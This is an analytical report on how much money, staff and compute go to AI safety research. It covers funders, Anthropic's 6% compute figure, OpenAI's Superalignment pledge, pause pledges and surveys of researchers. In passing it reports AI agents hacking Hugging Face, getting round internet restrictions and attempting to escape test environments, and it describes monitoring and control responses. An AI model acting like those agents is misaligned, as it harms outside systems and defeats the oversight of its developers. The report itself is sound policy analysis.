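Another test is to estimate salaries. About 600 people worked in technical safety research, according to a 2025 count. If each earns $200,000 and overheads double the cost, together they cost $240 million a year. (Overheads vary widely: total spending was 1.6 times wages at one safety nonprofit and 3.3 times at another.) For capability research to cost 100 times as much at the same cost per person, it would need 60,000 people, which is conceivable. To cost 10,000 times as much, it would need 6 million. Higher pay for capability researchers would reduce both numbers, but even at five times the pay, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would require 1.2 million people,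 so that ratio cannot describe the number of researchers or their salaries.

### How many people work on safety

The same count gives about 1,100 people working full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Technical researchers rose from 300 to 600, and people in policy, governance and advocacy from 100 to 500. The compiler searched for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated how many people each had from its website.

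The rise in policy staff is probably smaller than it looks. Organisations founded by 2022 account for about 290 of the 489 people on the 2025 policy list. Some of these organisations have grown since, but the earlier count very likely missed others. The largest of the newer employers is the European AI Office, with about 50 people.

The compiler also fitted a curve to the technical field's headcount and found growth of 21% a year since 2010. The compiler counted each organisation as having the same number of staff in every year of its existence, so a group with ten people in 2025 also counts as ten in 2015. This overstates the field's early size and understates its growth.

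The list undercounts some groups and overcounts others. It gives AISI 50 technical staff, although AISI now says it has over 100. It gives Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10, although a member of the centre counted 18. It also omits several Chinese groups, as well as university researchers who work on safety outside safety organisations. But it includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, and it credits 25 people to a Cambridge centre where one staff member guessed that perhaps a quarter of the work concerns the governance of very advanced AI.

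The list probably leaves out more people than it wrongly includes. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* repeats the figure of 1,100 but also reports an estimate from 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at large companies and universities. The list has only 85 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. Olson (2026) similarly writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A flight could hold several times 85 people, so both estimates are rough.

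The technical list also shows roughly what people work on. It counts about 120 people in interpretability and 11 in AI control, which is also rare among the conference papers. But the list assigns each organisation to only one category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count under interpretability, even if they work on something else.

Money is now growing faster than staff. Philanthropic funding in 2025 came to about $500,000 for each of the 1,100 people. If the field grew by a quarter in 2026, the expected $1.8 billion would come to about $1.3 million each. Many of these people work for companies or governments and receive none of it, so the amount for each of the others is higher. Donors could spend it on computing power, higher pay or new organisations, but they may struggle to find enough good projects.

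80,000 Hours has argued that AI safety lacks skilled people more than it lacks money, because experienced mentors are scarce and training takes years. But money pays for training, so a shortage of people may partly result from an earlier shortage of funds. Governments have particular difficulty hiring. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told a House hearing that experts in testing AI could easily earn more in the private sector. An institute with a fixed budget must then choose between fewer experts and less experienced ones.

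### Money for robot safety

Spending on safety in robotics is hard to measure because it seldom has its own budget line. An investment round for a humanoid maker pays for motors, factories, software and safety engineers, so the size of the round does not show how much goes to safety. A company can also use a safety plan to attract investors and then cut the plan, as Gruendel alleges Figure AI did.

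A few public grants are easier to identify. In NSF's programme, a Princeton team set out to build a system that supervises self-driving cars and home robots and intervenes when necessary. A University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic situations. The University of Pennsylvania, which houses the GRASP robotics lab, took part in two more projects, one of which brought roboticists together with specialists in mathematical proofs of safety. If each project received the programme's average award of about $1 million, the four received about $4 million in total.

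The British package of 2026 includes £60 million for a government fund that will begin investing in "physical and industrial AI", including robotics and autonomous systems. The package's security measures deal with biological threats, cyberattacks and the testing of AI models, and none is specifically for robots. Comparing the £60 million with NSF's $4 million would repeat the mistake of treating data-centre construction as research, because some of the money will go to companies that make no robots, and some robot makers will spend part of their share on safety.

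Robot safety also has funders that rarely appear in lists of AI safety donors. German accident insurers paid for the pain study, for example, and robot makers pay for much of the work on standards by sending engineers to the committees. The philanthropic table includes none of this money. Calculating a meaningful safety share for robotics would require manufacturers to report their spending on safety engineering separately from product development.

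### Dependence on a few funders

Coefficient supplied about 72% of the philanthropic total in 2025. If the 2026 forecasts are right, its share will fall to 56%, but Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation will together account for 90%. A change in one of these funders' priorities could affect much of the field.

The founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up the FTX Future Fund, which made about $32 million in AI safety grants between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund closed, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. The field lost a donor nearly half as large as Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder, which gave $73 million that year. FAR.AI says it seeks several funders to protect itself from changes in funding and to stay independent.

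Funders also influence what researchers study. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than through applications, so its staff's views on which problems matter strongly influence what it funds. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours efforts to restrict AI, such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Macroscopic concentrates on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems. The NSF projects, which universities proposed, include work on power grids, self-driving vehicles and mathematical guarantees, subjects that account for little of the safety organisations' headcount. This difference may be due as much to who applied as to who paid, particularly since Open Philanthropy helped to fund the NSF programme.

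The number of staff choosing grants also affects who gets funded. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, or one for every $14 million it expects to give in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has two people for an estimated $250 million. With so few staff, the easiest way to give away large sums is to make large grants to established organisations. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. Manifund, where individual grantmakers decide independently, averaged about $26,000 across 234 grants and can pay within days. A newcomer with an unusual idea has a better chance with a fund like Manifund, but such funds control very little of the money.

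Companies that build frontier models are also starting to fund safety research. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth, of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic and Microsoft also support the project. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends largely on the value of OpenAI. These donors understand the systems well and can offer access to them that others cannot. But a researcher who wants to study whether a company should delay its next model may hesitate to ask that company's foundation for money, and grant databases do not record proposals that researchers never write.

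Concentrated funding also has advantages, because a single donor can act quickly and support work that a committee would reject as too speculative. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety research years before Britain had an institute for it, and its $5 million helped NSF start its own programme. Public funding has not been more dependable so far, since NSF's programme is archived and the Alignment Project's promised second round is now unlikely in 2026.

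## Safety work inside the leading AI companies

In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety. No other frontier developer appears to have published such a figure. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to the problem of controlling future AI systems, but it worded the promise so loosely that outsiders could not check it. Outsiders have barely begun to measure safety work inside these companies, and almost everything else known about it comes from the companies themselves or from staff who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously.

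### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published the figure in September alongside measurements of how much of its research its model Claude leads and how closely people and software oversee its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. For the compute figure, it estimated how much of its research compute went to work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The total covers only research and development, so safety research would be a smaller share of all Anthropic's compute, which includes what it uses to answer customers' requests.

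Measuring compute has a clear advantage over the publication counts in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* because it includes research that a company never publishes. But the 6% figure excludes work that advances safety and capability equally, which Anthropic counts as capability, and deciding which work fits that description requires judgment. For example, a team that trains a model to be honest may consider the project mainly safety work, while a colleague may consider it a product improvement.

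Anthropic also points out, according to Infobae, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. An interpretability researcher can study a finished model on a modest number of chips, whereas training it took a data centre. Safety's share of researchers may therefore be well above its 6% share of compute. If each safety researcher used a quarter as much compute as each capability researcher, about 20% of the researchers would work on safety. But a low share of compute can also mean that safety researchers want more and don't get it, as happened at OpenAI.

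A single week is a small sample, and compute use can change from week to week as large training runs start and stop. If Anthropic had doubled its capability compute that week and kept its safety compute the same, the safety share would have been about 3%. Anthropic also paused some of its training later in the summer, so a figure for August might be quite different.

Safety's 6% share is a large amount of money. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the third quarter of 2026 at almost $10 billion, which is about $770 million a week. If half of that was for research (an invented figure), safety received about $23 million in the measured week. Over a year that would be $1.2 billion, more than twice what philanthropists gave to the whole field of AI safety in 2025. Anthropic's compute spending is also growing fourfold each year, according to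 Epoch AI. If that continues, Anthropic could halve safety's share over a year and still double the compute its safety researchers use.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni and Infobae both report that the safety share rises to 12% for research that AI itself carries out. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12% depending on the type of research. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-driven work of every kind used 12% of research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. Most of the coverage contradicts EconoTimes, but EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, which would give it good reason to publish the share they use.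 The 12% is therefore too uncertain to show that Claude's own research favours safety, though the 6% is not in dispute.

Ghaffary describes the compute as going to "safety monitoring", which differs from safety research. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at a time on its main internal platform, and software screened every action before an agent carried it out. The software blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 that month. Such screening prevents harm, but it is more like inspection than research. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring needs about 20% on top of the compute the monitored models use, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. At that rate, if a company monitored models that used half of its research compute, the monitoring would add another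 10% of its research compute, more than Anthropic's entire safety share.

### Disclosures since September

Anthropic chose to publish its compute figures partly because others could eventually check them. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Other developers have not yet published their own compute shares.

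OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest to disclosing how much research effort a leading AI company puts into safety. The number of workweeks that OpenAI's researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The company hired new people and moved existing researchers into this work. Growth sped up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

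The growth in safety research does not show whether its share of all research rose or fell. Suppose that safety took up 10% of OpenAI's research workweeks in January. By September, its share would have risen to 11.6% if all other research had grown by 50%, but fallen to 9% if other research had doubled. No other area grew by as many workweeks as safety, which makes a fall less likely, but several smaller increases could together have been enough to lower safety's share.

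Counting workweeks also leaves out the work AI agents do. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. If safety researchers relied on agents less than their colleagues, counting only workweeks would make their share of the research look larger than it was.

Outsiders have measured the speed of research at Anthropic, but not how much of it is for safety. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of AI models, had unusually close access to the company while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to AP (2026), the assessment found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most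 informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR adds that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are also unsure about it.

Readers of METR's assessment therefore have to rely on its judgement, which is still better than relying on Anthropic's, since METR has less to gain from a flattering answer. But a doubling in overall speed doesn't show whether safety research sped up as much as the rest, the comparison Chan and colleagues wanted companies to track.

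The newest disclosures concern capability. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has fallen over time at both companies, meaning that their models have improved. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only after reaching a particular milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

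Such a rule would address the question of lag directly, since companies could not advance capability until safety work allowed it. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore keep its loss within the limit and still make its models much more capable. The rule would also need a measure of understanding and monitoring as definite as pretraining loss, which the two published curves do not provide.

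### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, and they aimed to solve the main technical problems within four years. OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to this effort. Many people took the pledge as a budget for the team, including Shapira in an opinion piece from the same month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*.

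The team never received anything close to 20%, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article that draws on about six people who knew the team's work. They said that the team's computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and that executives routinely refused requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and the sources said that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

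Kahn's sources were mostly sympathetic to a team that had lost a dispute over resources. They were anonymous because some feared losing their jobs and others feared losing their shares in OpenAI. Departing staff had to sign agreements that let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never enforced this clause and would change the paperwork.

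Leike supported the main claim under his own name. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The sources disagreed about the cause. Five said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the staff forced Altman's return. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's loss of influence cannot explain the whole shortage.

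OpenAI disbanded the team, which still had about 25 members, within days of the two leaders' departure. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved them into its wider research organisation. Safety researchers who work beside the people building a model have a better chance of influencing it. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also wanted more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. But once the team's members had dispersed, outsiders could no longer compare a single group's compute with the pledge.

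In 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. The company answered that it was doing so, and that the 20% had always been for safety efforts across the company over several years. The original announcement partly supports this, because OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute. However, it had offered the compute for aligning superintelligence, while its answer to the senators referred to AI safety in general, which could include routine testing of a chatbot before release.

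A 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, found that the Superalignment team received only 1–2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discuss the investigation in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*. The figure fits with Kahn's report, although the two are not independent if some of the same people spoke to both publications. It is also hard to interpret because it could be a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later.

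### Why nobody could check the pledge

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth. The differences are large, particularly because the pledge covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept acquiring more.

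The table shows what share of OpenAI's total computing capacity the pledge would take up under each schedule if the company had secured 100 units by then and its total capacity tripled each year afterwards. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing at about that rate.

| Year of the pledge | Total capacity | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
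|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| Second | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Third | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Even on the most generous schedule, the promised compute would thus make up less than 1% of OpenAI's capacity by the fourth year, although the promise sounded like a fifth of the company. If OpenAI had meant to provide most of the compute at the end, a team that received 1% in the first year would have been on track. The New Yorker's figure therefore contradicts what most people understood in 2023, but it cannot prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written, because the four years run until July 2027.

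OpenAI also did not say how much compute it had secured or whether that included chips on order. It did not define which research would count, and it appointed nobody to check. If alignment training counted, a company could reach 20% without starting any new safety projects.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes what a company would need to do to publish a figure that others could check. The company would log every job on its chips, with the chip-hours used, the person responsible, and the code and data involved. It would convert hours on different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Each disclosure would include an estimate of its error and descriptions of about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random with odds proportional to the compute they used. An outside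 auditor would verify the disclosure.

Their example of a disclosure gives 64% of all compute to capability research, 4% to other research, 19% to serving customers and 4% to software that checks for misuse. The rest is idle or handles customer requests that later feed into training. The other research is 4% of all compute but about 6% of research compute, so a company could publish either percentage for the same work. Anyone comparing a future disclosure with Anthropic's 6% would need to know whether the company's figure was a share of all compute or of research compute.

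Dean and Larsen treat work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise would rather misclassify harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. Their definition is meant for limiting how much compute companies use to improve their models, and a company under such a limit would have an incentive to relabel its projects. The same strictness is a drawback when measuring safety effort, because it excludes much of the work that serves both aims. Using this definition to argue that safety is neglected would therefore be partly circular.

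Dean and Larsen think an audit with additional safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm that a company had cut capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%, as in their example of a slowdown. But if the 6% means six percentage points of all compute, the error would be larger than the 4% of compute that goes to non-capability research in their example.

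### Promises to pause

A compute pledge concerns how much safety research a company does, while a pledge to pause requires it to stop development until the safety work has caught up. Anthropic had made such a pledge to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling models with dangerous abilities. It would stop training a model whose abilities reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe.

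Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and adopted more flexible responses, Semafor reported. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone unless regulators acted.

This reasoning is persuasive if a pause would only hand the lead to a less careful developer. But a pledge matters most under competition. A company far ahead of its rivals can pause without losing much, whether or not it has promised to, so a commitment that lapses when rivals are close changes little about what the company would do.

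In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reports an exchange about the company's record. Nathan Calvin, a critic, listed the abandoned pledge and the company's comment that "you can’t do safety from second place" among Anthropic's retreats. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of decisions that had favoured safety, including a delay to the Mythos model, very strict filters on biology and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. The blogger accepts that these decisions came at substantial cost, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. The decisions are evidence that the company will sometimes give up revenue for safety, though they don't oblige it to do so again.

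A commercial contract can also undo a promise without the public noticing. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker investigation on Amodei's time at OpenAI. The company's charter said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. As OpenAI negotiated a deal with Microsoft, Amodei ranked preserving this clause first among his safety demands, and Altman agreed. Amodei then discovered that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman says he does not remember this. Amodei is not a neutral witness, since he now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, but checking the contract could settle whether the provision was there.

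### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, it and OpenAI both paused some training anyway. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," the company wrote, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller runs to test how models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked.

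Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a system that blocks apparent attempts by a model to escape its test environment. OpenAI's new monitoring system automatically pauses the model if staff don't resolve an alert within 30 minutes.

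In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes more permanent changes. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the research environment to find its weaknesses. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The company also requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because meeting the company's standards took more time.

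These decisions are evidence that a company can slow down despite competition, since two close rivals did so within weeks of each other though no law required it. But both waited until their agents had attacked or otherwise acted against real systems, and each decided for itself when to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify, and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. The controls that the companies introduced over the summer also came late, since their models could already get past the earlier ones.

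Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work, more than the 85 technical safety researchers in the 2025 headcount of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined. The transfers began in April, so the incidents the company reported in late July cannot explain all of them. Security work such as closing a network connection makes a laboratory safer but does not add to knowledge about alignment, so a company can increase its safety effort considerably without expanding its safety research.

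### Comparing companies from outside

Job advertisements are one of the few sources that outsiders can examine without a company's help. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI. Counting the ones for safety jobs would show whether each company was trying to hire more safety researchers relative to its other staff, and whether that changed after July. Nobody appears to have published such a count. It would miss internal transfers like Anthropic's, and one advertisement may fill several jobs. Job titles are also ambiguous, since "safety" can refer to alignment research or to removing abusive messages.

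For the AI Safety Index, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, independent reviewers grade AI companies on subjects such as risk assessment, governance and their published safety frameworks. The reviewers use public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The grades are useful for comparing policies, but they do not measure how much safety research each company does. Reviewers also have more to credit when a company discloses more.

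In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators that will have access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the existing safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

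OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under a voluntary accord with the White House. It announced them around the time California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts rapid growth above safety. No court has tested those claims yet. The evaluators' findings may provide better evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards work, but none of the four is responsible for measuring how much of the company's research is for safety.

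Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measurements such as those it published in September. If those measurements include the allocation of compute, the evaluators could check how Anthropic classifies work that serves both safety and capability, and whether one week in July was typical.

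## What researchers say, and what publication rewards

About seven in ten AI researchers who answer surveys say safety research should have higher priority. That proportion has barely changed since 2019, although the safety share of conference papers has risen many times over, so opinion is a poor guide to how much safety research exists. Publication influences research more directly because researchers' careers depend on it. Results are easier to publish when a reviewer can see or score them, which seems to affect the type of published safety research more than its amount.

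### Seven in ten want more

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times. In one question, it asks them how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now, and offers five answers from "much less" to "much more". It defines safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round of the survey. The 2,778 participants had recently published at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. To keep the survey short, the organisers put many questions to only some participants. Of the 1,329 who answered the question on safety research, 70% wanted such research to have more priority.

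The latest round came out in September 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before the break-ins and training pauses of 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. They analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake, and 72% wanted more or much more safety research.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey in which another team asked NeurIPS and ICML authors a similar question. The table shows its result alongside those of AI Impacts.

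| Survey taken | People who took part | Response rate | Want more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 47% |
| 2019 (other team) | 524 | 20% | 68% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 70% |
| 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 72% |

The only large change came between 2016 and 2019, and *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cautions that the two surveys defined safety differently. With 1,329 answers, chance can move a result of 70% by about 2.5 percentage points in either direction, so the four results since 2019 are consistent with no change.

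Over the same five years, the safety share of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% to 4.2%. The question was about priority relative to the present, so one might have expected fewer people to ask for more. The answers fit three explanations: respondents may have thought the risks had grown as fast as the research, they may have wanted far more than 4.2% all along, or they may not have known what the share was.

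Nobody told respondents how much safety research there was. A researcher who believes safety makes up 2% of AI research and wants 5% will choose "more", and so will one who believes it makes up 20% and wants 30%. Their identical answers don't show that they disagree about both the current share and what it should be. It would be more informative to ask people to estimate the current share and then state the share they want.

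The question also leaves out trade-offs, since more money or staff for safety may mean less for something else. In the 2024 survey, respondents said what worldwide pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. If both sets of answers describe the same population, at least 38% want more safety research without wanting slower progress, which is more than half of those who want more safety research.

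Respondents who ask for more safety research may be thinking of problems other than alignment, such as detecting fake videos. In the same survey, 83% thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio cites another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

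Wording can change the results of such surveys a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098, even though an occupation is mostly a set of tasks. The priority question might also get quite different answers if it named what would lose funding.

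### Who answers, and who doesn't

Critics of these surveys worry about low response rates. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a reader argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the 2023 survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also said the results might be biased towards alarm. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people had underestimated how robust the method is because they misunderstood it.

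In their peer-reviewed paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that they addressed this problem by paying participants, giving few hints about the subject before people agreed to take part, and checking for signs of bias. They found none that would change the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of AI that is smarter than people, so committed campaigners probably did not dominate the sample, though a milder skew is possible.

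In 2024, about 10% of those invited replied, and 72% of the people in the analysis wanted more safety research. A majority of everyone invited would also want more unless support among the other 90% was below about 48%, or 24 percentage points lower than among respondents. If the gap were smaller, the 72% would be too high, but there would still be a majority.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2025 paper's research. Both also fund AI safety work and would probably welcome evidence that researchers want more of it. But the anonymised data and the full list of questions are public, so a sceptic can repeat the analysis.

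The sample probably also under-represents staff at frontier developers, which publish less than they used to at the six venues. None of the six is a robotics conference, and no survey appears to have asked roboticists the same question. Their views are known mainly through individuals who speak out, such as Melonee Wise, who has complained about the humanoid industry's silence on safety. Researchers could put the AI Impacts question to authors at ICRA or CoRL almost unchanged, but they would need to specify whether collision avoidance counts as safety research.

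### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by employees of frontier developers, gives some idea of opinion in the companies that the surveys largely miss. Someone who agrees with its warning about losing control of AI could favour slower capability research, faster safety research or both.

By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list. They included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The list includes well-known safety researchers, but also a recruiter, an account executive and a labour economist, so it is not a poll of researchers.

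A petition records only agreement. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees (an invented figure), its 533 signatories would be 11% of the staff. The other 89% might disagree, not have seen the statement, or never sign anything. Differences between companies in the number of signatories are just as hard to interpret. Dario Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, so his employees had little reason to fear for their jobs if they signed too, and some may have felt obliged to.

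The names at the top are more useful evidence. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jared Kaplan, who holds the equivalent post at Anthropic, all of whom help decide how much staff and compute go to safety. Their signatures show that concern about the pace of development is respectable inside these companies, but not how much capability research the companies would give up because of it. Anthropic's 6% of research compute is better evidence of that.

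### What highly cited papers praise

Researchers can sincerely want more safety research and still spend their time on work that advances their careers. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022) gives some idea of what that work looked like before ChatGPT. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues went line by line through 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers, published in 2008–09 and 2018–19, and marked each quality presented as a reason to value the work.

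They found 59 such values. The most frequent were performance, generalisation, quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project met a need in society, and 1% discussed its potential for harm.

None of the six leading values is a form of safety, but the study can't show that these values led to the papers' citations. It has no comparison group of little-cited papers, which may express the same values. The 1% also partly reflects how abstract much of the field is, since a paper on a faster optimisation method may have no specific harm to discuss. Even the newer papers are from 2019 or earlier, so describing the field today would require a new sample.

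Performance does well because reviewers have several papers to read and little time. If a method scores 74 on a familiar benchmark where the previous best was 71, they can grasp the contribution at once and compare it with other papers. A new ability is even easier to convey, because one clear example shows that it exists.

### Proving that nothing goes wrong

Safety claims often concern things that do not happen, and these take far more evidence. Suppose a system causes harm with probability p each time someone uses it, independently of the other times. The chance of n uses without harm is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, researchers need enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for small p gives

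p ≈ 3 / n.

One successful trial is enough to show that a robot can fold a shirt, but researchers would need about 3 million trials without an accident to show that its accident rate is below one in a million. After 100 such trials, the true rate could still be 3%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about twelve and a half years, travelling day and night at 25 miles per hour. No doctoral student could run such a test, and the software would change many times before it ended.

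Some safety research avoids this difficulty because its results are successes. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards once has shown that they can fail, whereas one who builds a better safeguard has to argue that attackers won't get past it, and someone else's paper may refute that claim a month later. Publication is therefore likely to favour attacks over defences. The 2026 conference count included far more papers on red-teaming than on control, which is consistent with this, but control is also a much younger subject.

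Findings that a method doesn't work are also awkward to publish. Fanelli (2012), in *Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries*, examined more than 4,600 papers that tested a hypothesis, drawn from across the sciences. The proportion reporting support for their hypothesis rose by over 22% between 1990 and 2007. Machine-learning researchers have run workshops since 2020 for good ideas that failed, which suggests that such results are hard to get into the main conference programme.

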